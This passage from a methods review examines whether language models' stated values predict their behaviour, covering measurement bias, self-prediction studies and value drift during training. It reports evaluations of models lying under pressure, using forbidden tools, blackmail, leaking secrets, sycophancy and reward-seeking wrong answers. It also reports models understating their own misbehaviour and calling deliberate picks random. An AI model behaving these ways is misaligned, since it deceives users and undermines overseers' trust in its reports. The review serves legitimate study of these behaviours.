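Suppose the true correlation between a value and a behaviour is 0.6 across models, and a researcher measures each with a single item of reliability 0.55. The expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.55 × 0.55) = 0.33. With two long scales, each of reliability 0.915, it would be 0.55. In a sample of 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The researcher would therefore usually miss the link with single items and find it with long scales.

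Long scales can make models' scores about as reliable as people's. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 100 people answered a 57-item value questionnaire in three blocks. A single block had a reliability of 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the group of values, and all three together reached 0.85 to 0.94. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire designed for language models, whose scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs.

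Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a true one of 0.6. Correcting the weak correlations in Shen and colleagues' study this way would raise them too much, because the researchers had already averaged each model's values over several prompts and option formats. The estimate also depends on what the researcher varies between repeated measurements. For example, Mistral-7B's questionnaire answers would seem perfectly reliable if the prompt never changed.

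### How a shared format creates one

Suppose a researcher always lists honesty as option A in the value questions and the honest action as option A in the dilemmas. A model that tends to pick option A will seem to value honesty and act honestly, while one that tends to pick option B will seem to do neither. Across many models, stated values and behaviour would then correlate even if the content of the questions had no effect on the answers.

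Rating scales have the same problem if some models tend to give higher numbers than others. If values and behaviour were unrelated across models, but this tendency accounted for 80% of the variation in each measure, the two scores would still correlate at 0.8.

A figure that high is plausible. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in which some items describe a trait and others describe its opposite. They modelled each answer as

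answer = *m* + *k*(*t* − *m*) + *b* + random error,

where *m* is the middle of the scale, *t* is the model's level of the trait and *b* is its tendency towards high or low numbers. *k* is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones.

A model with an average level of anxiety (*t* = 3 on a five-point scale) and *b* = 1 would answer 4 both to "I worry about things" and to the reversed item "I keep my cool". A researcher who used only the first item would call the model anxious, and one who used only the second would call it calm. Adding half the difference between the two answers to the midpoint gives the correct level: 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3.

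Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to the bias *b*, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but still biased. The bias was also fairly stable within similar questionnaires, so a model can give consistent scores that have little to do with the trait. Tasks that required choices had the same problem.

Their study covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the percentages may not apply to values. Schwartz's portraits have no reversed items, but centring the scores corrects for any tendency that raises all the ratings equally.

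Researchers disagree about the cause. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also found that models distinguish ordinary from reversed items less sharply than people do, but suggests that this happens because models misread reversed or negated statements. Meyer and colleagues found almost the same pattern after removing the negated items, which counts against negation as the main cause in their data. If models do misread reversed items, taking half the difference would underestimate how much their traits vary.

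Whichever explanation is right, researchers could avoid the shared rating scale by recording what a model does in a task instead of asking it to rate actions on the scale it used for values. They would still have to vary the position of the options in any task that lists them.

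## Testing whether a model's stated values predict its own behaviour

People who ask a model about its values usually want to know what it will do. The simplest check is to record the model's stated values and, separately, its choices in concrete situations, then compare the two.

### Comparing statements with choices

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with their choices of action, using a test called ValueActionLens. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 scenarios, such as health in Nigeria. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's work, they used a language model to write one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for 14,784 actions in total. They then asked seven other models or versions whether they agreed with each value in each scenario and, in a separate task, had them choose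 between the two actions.

Statements and choices disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases for each model. But the models endorsed most values, so the two would often have matched by luck. Shen, Clark and Mitra therefore used a score that ignores the cases where a model endorsed the value both times:

F1 = 2 × (cases where it rejected the value both times) ÷ (2 × those cases + mismatches).

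GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18. From GPT-4o-mini's score and its 1,144 mismatches, we estimate that it chose the matching action about 93% of the time when it stated agreement with a value, but only about half the time when it stated disagreement. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, it rejected the value and then chose the action that expressed it. A model that rejects values too readily in one task or endorses them too readily in the other will get a low score even if it ranks the values in the same order in both tasks.

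In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. They had two models write possible responses that expressed Schwartz's ten values, then arranged the responses into questions with four options. Five American and five Chinese models answered these questions and a 40-item questionnaire by Schwartz.

The models distributed their choices across the values in almost the same way, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair of models. But the values they declared in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those they enacted in their choices. Failure to recognise the values is unlikely to be the main reason, because four of the models picked out the response that expressed a named value 89% of the time.

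Declared and enacted values correlated at 0.41 among the 47 people, of 55 recruited, who passed the attention checks, close to the models' 0.32. Each correlation was calculated across ten values, too few to distinguish a weak relationship from a fairly strong one.

People differed from each other far more than models did, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this variety is noise, because each person answered only about 107 scenario questions, while most models answered all 15,000. If everyone had the same underlying priorities, and the true shares of the ten values had a standard deviation of three percentage points, two people's results would still correlate at only about 0.5 because of the small number of questions. But noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of −0.79.

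An apparent gap between what a model says and what it chooses can also come from badly matched questions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. They then told each model that it was Peter, who earns $80,000, and had it choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. A model could truthfully say that most people put looks first and still choose the richer woman. Its first answer is a belief about people, so a mismatch between the two answers is not evidence about the model's own values.

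### Why a good match would still be ambiguous

Even if a model's statements had closely matched its choices in all of these tests, shared training data could have caused both. This is plausible because models agree about so much. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), all twenty models, from ten providers, had similar preferences when they had to carry out the tasks they chose.

A model's statements could predict its behaviour well without containing anything specific to that model. Suppose 80% of the variation in a model's behaviour across situations is common to all models, and each model's statements describe only that common part. The model's statements would then correlate with its behaviour at √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and any other model's statements would predict its behaviour equally well.

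Someone could still use such statements to learn how AI assistants generally behave, but they would be useless for choosing between two assistants or finding out whether one of them is an exception. For example, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini's questionnaire answers were less like those of the other models, with an average correlation of 0.70, yet its choices were the same as theirs.

### Whether a model's predictions are about that model

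In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) designed a test to separate knowledge of one model from knowledge of AI models in general. They used nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured behaviour is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts this rate for each subject, and Blandfort and Pawar correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it abandons correct answers more often, and scores zero if it predicts the same rate for every subject.

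The table shows correlations for three ways of predicting a model's behaviour. In the two middle columns, the model had seen the exact test items.

| Behaviour | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating demographic groups differently in decisions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
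| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
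| Average | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

#### Guarding against noise and lucky settings

A low correlation might only mean that the behaviour was hard to measure. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. For example, if a model's true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects, and researchers measure each rate with 20 questions, sampling error adds about 10 points of noise and the ceiling is about 0.83. They left out cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the rest, models that had seen the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise in the behaviour measure does not explain the weak results.

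The researchers also kept part of the data aside as a frozen test set. They chose the question wording and other settings on the remaining data, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the test set once. In the remaining data, models' stated values seemed to carry information specific to each model in two evaluations, predicting its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by 0.21 and 0.17. In the test set, these advantages were −0.11 and 0.03.

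#### Taking the self out of the question

When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. The correlation may have been this low because they did not understand what the test involved. Showing them the exact items raised it to 0.24 and largely removed this explanation. In the longer tests, where the model acts as an agent, it still saw only the opening, so it may not have foreseen how the conversation would develop.

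The increase does not show that models have self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar included a generic-subject control, which asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general". On the same items, these answers predicted the model's behaviour at 0.28. The difference from the model's answers about itself was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably small.

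A model might still imagine itself in the situation if the description addresses it as "you". To check this, the researchers rewrote the surrounding text in the third person. Asking about the model and asking about a typical AI assistant again worked about equally well.

Each model predicted its own behaviour on the same items. The average of the other models' answers correlated at 0.35 with a model's behaviour, which was higher than the correlation for its own answer. This comparison slightly favours the group, because averaging cancels out some of the errors. In a fairer comparison using single models' answers, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models.

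Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models predict their own behaviour better when given their own record. When models were shown their measured rates in other conditions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. A separate model given the same records reached 0.28, but it may have been better at reading them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also gave models each other's records. The models predicted about equally well from their own record and from another model's (0.24 and 0.25).

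#### How much there was to know

Other models' measured behaviour gave the best predictions, at 0.53, without anyone asking the model anything. This does not mean that a self-report has to exceed 0.53 to be informative, because it could contain information that the other models' behaviour lacks. The comparison shows how much behaviour the models share. If *r* is the correlation with other models' behaviour and *c* is the noise ceiling, the share specific to the model is about

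1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)².

This share was about 4% for exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Poor self-prediction means little for exam questions, where there was almost nothing specific to each model to know. It should mean more for rule-breaking, but each airline test had only seven conditions in the test set, so the correlations are very uncertain.

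Once the analysis controlled for other models' behaviour, predictions from a description added nothing detectable. Predictions from the exact items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Some of this correlation may reflect self-knowledge, but it may also reflect features of the items that affect AI models generally and that the average of this small group of models did not capture.

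Most of these questions asked for predicted rates, not values. But one version presented the situation as a conflict between two values and asked how the model would weigh them. The correlation between the model's answers and its behaviour was 0.09.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports had an advantage of 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

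#### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" led models to predict more favourable rates than asking about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower when they worked from a description and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving lower numbers whenever the question was about them.

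The answers suggest how this happens. A model often states a policy when asked what it would do, such as "I would not", and predicts exactly 0%, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. A correlation can miss this bias because subtracting 15 points from every prediction doesn't change the correlation.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, when its behaviour can't be measured directly. This removes much of the bias, but the predictions are no more accurate overall. With the exact items, the average error was 24 points for the general question and 23 for the question about the model itself. Models overestimated the rate of lying under pressure with both questions, and by more with the general one.

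#### Training models to predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, which showed how much a model's willingness to endorse a statement depended on whether endorsing it meant answering "yes" or "no". After training, all four were better at predicting this tendency in categories they had not trained on.

Fine-tuning also changed the behaviour the models were predicting. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed less, and its predictions matched its old and new behaviour about equally well.

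The improvement did not carry over broadly to the main evaluations. All four models became better at predicting how they would treat demographic groups. In three of them, some of the gain came from behaving more like other models, but part of it remained after the researchers accounted for that.

Training models instead to predict features of their next response had equally narrow effects. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on that task rose from 46% to 74%, but its self-reports in the main evaluations barely improved, from 0.18 to 0.19. A model can therefore learn to predict its reply to one prompt without learning how it tends to behave across many prompts.

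### Where stated values do predict behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings. They say that none of the studies had a baseline that predicts a model's behaviour without consulting that model. A prediction can be useful without such a baseline, but it is unclear why it works.

#### Preferences and advice

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest link between stated preferences and behaviour. Five models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and said which they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57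 to 0.83.

The conversations were separate, so a model could not have been repeating an earlier answer to seem consistent. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences.

Each correlation compares a model's preferences with its own advice, but preferences the models share could account for much of it. If all five preferred the same recipients, one model's preferences would also predict another's advice. Correlating each model's preference ranking with the other models' advice would test this.

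The link was much weaker for the quality of the models' work. In a reading test, users said they would donate their winnings to a named recipient if the model answered correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference on longer tasks that models carried out as agents.

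#### Preferences as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether models' preferences affect their work. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of the same model's other choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and varied whether that outcome was near the top or the bottom of the model's ranking.

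Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The researchers changed only the promised outcome, so a hidden common cause cannot explain the result. For these tasks, the rankings described what a model would choose but not what it would work harder for.

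The harmful outcomes did reduce the quality of the models' work, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that training had probably taught models to oppose. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same research, describes the models' rankings as generally similar. The models therefore did worse work because of an aversion they probably share, rather than a preference specific to one of them.

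Results from games are also mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from models' answers to questions and uses those preferences to predict choices in the last round of several games. It uses the last round because no later moves can affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

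#### Values inferred from earlier choices

Two of the five studies inferred values from what models chose or wrote instead of asking them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 values by models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The rankings predicted risky choices in those dilemmas and behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of how models handle harmful requests.

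Slama and colleagues point out that the link with HarmBench is a correlation between models. Such a correlation depends on differences between models, so features they all share cannot produce it, but differences in safety training could. A developer that trains a model more heavily to refuse harmful requests may also change which values it favours in dilemmas, without either change causing the other.

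Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether the value rankings in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* also hold in longer conversations. They picked 20 pairs of values on which models seemed to disagree and had another AI system question four models about them. When the ranking put one value well above another, the model usually favoured the higher-ranked value in conversation too.

They also checked whether differences between two models' rankings predicted differences in their conversations, which partly controls for what models share. The rankings predicted these differences for only some pairs of models. The test used only 20 pairs of values, chosen because models disagreed about them, so the result may not hold for values in general.

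When Hua and colleagues ranked more than 3,000 narrow values, the rankings for Claude and Grok were negatively correlated. Huang and colleagues, who used ten broad values, found near-identical choices. How much models appear to share therefore depends partly on which values researchers ask about.

Hua and colleagues also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values. This generally did not make models more likely to comply, possibly because safety training creates firm rules about refusals that outweigh other values.

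Blandfort and Pawar say the remaining two studies also lacked a baseline for what models share. One is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues, whose method Zhou and Ackerman used to fit their rankings. The other is work by Ren and colleagues on AI wellbeing.

#### Preferences that affect "random" choices

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect choices that are meant to be random. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred. These models remained biased even with access to a clock, which they could have used to choose randomly.

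This is better evidence than a link between a model's answers to two requests for its opinion, because the user wanted a choice that did not depend on the model's preferences. But it doesn't show whether the preferences are specific to each model. If models generally prefer hiking to gambling, one model's ratings could predict another's picks.

Models mostly described these picks as random, even when a summary of their reasoning showed that they had deliberately chosen a favourite. So a model's stated preference can predict its choice while its explanation of that choice is wrong.

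### The reasons a model gives for its choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons models give with the pattern of their decisions. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems concerned policies and software. The study covered four families of models, each with and without extended reasoning.

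Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. If *p* is the probability of choosing drug A, their formula is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage on the attribute).

Suppose the constant is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are equally durable. The sum is 1.5 + 0.4 − 2.4 = −0.5, which gives about a 38% chance of choosing A, so the formula predicts B, mainly because of safety. A model that chooses B but cites "efficacy" has cited an attribute that favoured A.

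On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices. The attribute that the model named matched the formula's main reason in 61.0% of cases.

These figures overstate the gap. The formula's main reason always supports the option it predicts, so when the model chose the other option, a reason that supported its actual choice could not match. If models always gave a reason that favoured their choice, the match rate would be 0.610 ÷ 0.804, or about 76%, in the cases where the formula predicted the choice correctly. But often only two or three attributes favour the chosen option, so even a guess would frequently match.

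Many mismatches also occurred when the leading attributes had nearly equal influence. Freedman and Toni compared the model's stated reason with the attribute that best explained its actual choice. The two differed in 42% of these close cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute had much more influence than the others.

To test which reason mattered more, the researchers then took 314 cases in which the stated and estimated reasons differed and removed information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute that the formula had identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. The stated reasons therefore gave some indication of what affected the decision, but past choices were a better guide.

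### A checklist for claims about stated values and conduct

1. Do the statement and the behaviour concern the same thing? A belief about what most people want is not a preference of the model.
2. Did the model do something, or did it only choose between described actions? Advice, effort and refusals can each give a different result.
3. Did researchers collect the statement and the behaviour in separate conversations, and vary the answer format? As Mahajan and colleagues found, adding neutral options can change the correlation considerably.
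4. How high could the correlation have been, given the noise in the behaviour measure?
5. Does the same question about AI systems in general predict the behaviour equally well? Do another model's answers?
6. Does the correlation run across situations or across models? Shared knowledge of AI systems can produce the first. Differences in safety training can produce the second.
7. Did the researchers fix their questions and settings before they looked at the test data?
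8. Are the predicted rates accurate, or only in the right order? A model can rank situations correctly and still understate how often it misbehaves in all of them.
9. If the study found no link, did it show that the behaviour could change and that the measure would have detected it?
10. Did anyone test for influence by changing the value or the incentive and then observing the behaviour?

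## Tracking a model's values through training

The checkpoints a developer saves during training form a panel of one model, with each checkpoint as a wave. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions and see when the answers change.

Studying saved checkpoints avoids many of the difficulties of human panels. Every checkpoint remains available unless someone deletes it. Answering a question doesn't change a saved checkpoint, so its earlier answers can't affect its later ones. Researchers who think of a better question can test it on the oldest checkpoint, but they can't put a new question to a 40-year-old nurse as she was at 25. If the developer shares the training data, researchers can also examine everything the model was trained on between two waves.

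Researchers can also turn the panel into an experiment by training two copies of one checkpoint on different data and comparing the results. The copies start out identical, so no stable trait or earlier training can explain a difference between them. By contrast, a lottery that sends trainee nurses to a hospice or a clinic makes the two groups similar only on average. Training has some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so a careful experiment would train several copies on each dataset.

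If a model's answers about honesty change during a single training run, training must have changed them, because nothing else happened to the model. But without a comparison copy, the run doesn't show which feature of the training was responsible.

### Measuring drift

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints in this way in *Value Drifts*. They started with 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. They removed purely factual questions and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics (550 in total), including immigration, abortion, climate change and the death penalty. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

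Each checkpoint answered every question five times, which gives 250 answers per topic. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, was neutral on, or opposed the topic. A "yes" to the question above counts as opposing immigration, so a model can't look supportive just because it tends to agree. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

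A model's value on topic T is the average of these probabilities, written as a vector of three numbers that add up to 1:

v(T) = (support, neutral, oppose).

These are stated positions on particular issues, closer to what Bardi and colleagues call attitudes than to Schwartz's ten values. Bhatia and colleagues describe how they change with two measures, which they calculate separately for each stance:

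drift magnitude = probability at the end of a training stage − probability at the start

drift time = steps until the probability first comes within the margin of error of its most extreme value ÷ total steps in the stage.

The most extreme value is the peak if the probability rises and the low point if it falls. Suppose a training stage has 2,000 steps, and a model's answers about immigration change as follows.

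| Step | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The drift magnitude is 0.62 − 0.30 = +0.32 for neutral, −0.19 for support and −0.13 for oppose. The three magnitudes always sum to zero. Neutral peaks at 0.63. If the margin of error is 0.04, the first checkpoint within that margin of the peak is at step 1,000, so the drift time is 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5.

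With a margin of error of 0.12, the checkpoint at step 500 would already have been close enough, and the drift time would be 0.25. An unreliable probe can therefore make a change look faster than it was. Drift magnitude compares only the two ends of a stage, so it would be zero for a stance that rose and then fell back to where it started.

### Fine-tuning sets most of the stances early

Bhatia and colleagues began with four models that had only been pretrained, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned copies of each on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model generated from 175 examples written by people.

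The smallest Llama model's stance on immigration depended heavily on the training dataset. When it was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When it was trained on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The other models' stances also generally changed early and more strongly on WildChat.

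The change may have taken even less time than the recorded drift time of 0.09. WildChat training took roughly 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 is about the earliest drift time they could have recorded.

Some of that early jump may be a measurement effect. A model that has only been pretrained often continues a question instead of answering it, so the researchers added the word "Response:" to the questions for these models only. The wording therefore changed between the first wave and the second, much as the European Social Survey changed its questionnaire between rounds. This change doesn't affect the comparison between the two datasets, because both copies had the same starting measurement and it cancels out. The gap of 0.37 in neutral answers comes from what happened after the copies separated.

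The two datasets differ in size, subject and style, so the experiment can't isolate the feature responsible. The stances in the data are a good candidate, because each model moved towards the stance that was most common in its data. Among the examples related to their topics, the researchers classified 72.3% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive.

In a sample of 500 WildChat examples classed as "neutral", 62% were refusals or close to it, and only 38% discussed the topic in a balanced way. Bhatia and colleagues trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, the model used in those conversations. A model trained on these refusals may have learned to avoid the subject of immigration without adopting a more moderate position on it.

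WildChat can also be a common cause of similar values in different models. If two companies fine-tuned their models on it, both models would avoid political topics, even though neither had any contact with the other. Measuring only the finished models would show that they are alike, but not that the shared data made them so.

### Why preference optimization usually changed less

The researchers next applied preference optimization to the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They compared three methods:

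- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** first trains a separate model to score answers as people would. The main model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** skips the scoring model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the probabilities that the starting model gave them.
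- **Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** doesn't refer back to the starting model. It pushes the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

The table shows how much the probability of support changed with one of the two datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

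Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits most of the table, but the change of 0.27 is larger than the rise in support for immigration that came from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Preference optimization mostly left the stances from fine-tuning in place, but the probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine cases, by between 0.05 and 0.24.

They attribute this to the data, because in most pairs the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration are mildly supportive, favouring the better-written one doesn't train the model to take a different position.

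The researchers tested this by building a dataset of clearly contrasting answers. For each of 9,453 prompts, another language model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. The researchers labeled the supporting answers as preferred in one version of the experiment and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The next table gives the results for the small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. The averages over the 11 topics are calculated from the published figures.

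| Method | Rise in support when support was preferred: immigration | Average of 11 topics | Rise in opposition when opposition was preferred: immigration | Average of 11 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.42 | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Preference optimization can therefore change a model's stances a great deal if the preferred and rejected answers differ in stance. The two versions used the same prompts and answers with opposite labels, so differences in subject or style can't explain why DPO moved the model in opposite directions.

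The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods, so some of DPO's advantage may come from that setting.

They also suggest that DPO amplifies stances the model already tends to express and moves only part of the way towards others. The results for immigration are compatible with this, but those for abortion are not. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 when it was the preferred stance, so it must have started at 0.10 or below and ended as the dominant stance. Racism was also an exception, because support fell by 0.07 when the supportive answers were preferred.

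### Before fine-tuning, and beyond stances

*Value Drifts* starts after pretraining, so it can't show where the models' first stances came from. It also records what models say about immigration or abortion, not what they do.

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind made a comparison that comes closer to measuring how models behave. They took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released models. The released models had also been through later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

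The two versions behaved very similarly in most respects on tests covering ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of making its code faster. The later stages of training therefore seem to have had little effect on how the model behaved in these tests. It is unclear how much of this behavior came from fine-tuning and how much from pretraining, because each version had undergone both. The researchers do not extend the finding to other model families.

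### Selection by developers

Training a model on WildChat rather than Alpaca is influence, not selection, because the data change the model. But developers can't control a model's traits simply by choosing its training examples. Google DeepMind reports that removing fine-tuning examples with an undesirable property is often a surprisingly poor way to keep that property out of the model.

Suppose a company trains four copies of a checkpoint that scores 0.30 on a test of honesty, and the copies end at 0.34, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46. It releases the copy that scores 0.46. That copy changed by 0.16 during training, but the average copy changed by only 0.10, which is the change the company should expect if it repeats the training once and releases the result. The other 0.06 is due to selection among the finished copies.

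Anyone who sees only the starting checkpoint and the released model will attribute the full 0.16 to training. To separate selection from influence, a researcher also needs the scores of the three discarded copies, which are like the recruits who quit the police.

Selection can also make a model's values appear to change when they haven't. Suppose all four copies have a true score of 0.40, but the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-scoring copy will score about 0.45 on average. When someone tests that copy again after release, it will score about 0.40, as if it had become less honest. Retesting the chosen copy with new questions before release would reveal the error.

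#### When the environment selects agents

Selection can go on for many generations if developers keep copying the agents that do well and discarding the rest. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a mathematical model of this process in *Alignment by Socialization*. Each agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. It rewards the same choice for every agent in a generation, and agents that made the other choice leave no copies.

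An agent that always completes the task has the best chance of being rewarded, 80%. But if every agent does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. Suppose each rewarded agent leaves two copies, and the same share of the population completes the task in every generation.

| Share that completes the task | Chance that an agent is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation |
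|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction |

A population grows fastest when its share matches how often the environment rewards the task. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and several populations with different fixed shares compete, the one with an 80% share will eventually outnumber the others. Selection will then have made the agents' disposition look well suited to the environment, although no agent learned anything.

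Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that keep count of which choices earned rewards and adjust their behaviour accordingly. With enough experience, these agents also come to complete the task 80% of the time, but this time because the setting influences their behaviour. The researchers call this socialization when people supply the rewards, the word Bardi and colleagues use for a job's effect on a recruit.

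Measuring only the final agents would give the same 80% in both cases. If the environment then began to reward only task completion, an agent with a fixed disposition would behave as before, while one that learns would shift towards the task. The more experience the learning agent had, the more slowly it would shift.

The result depends on strict assumptions, including that agents without a reward leave no copies. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas on small neural networks, and they say these tests do not show that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models.

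### Models that reason about their own training

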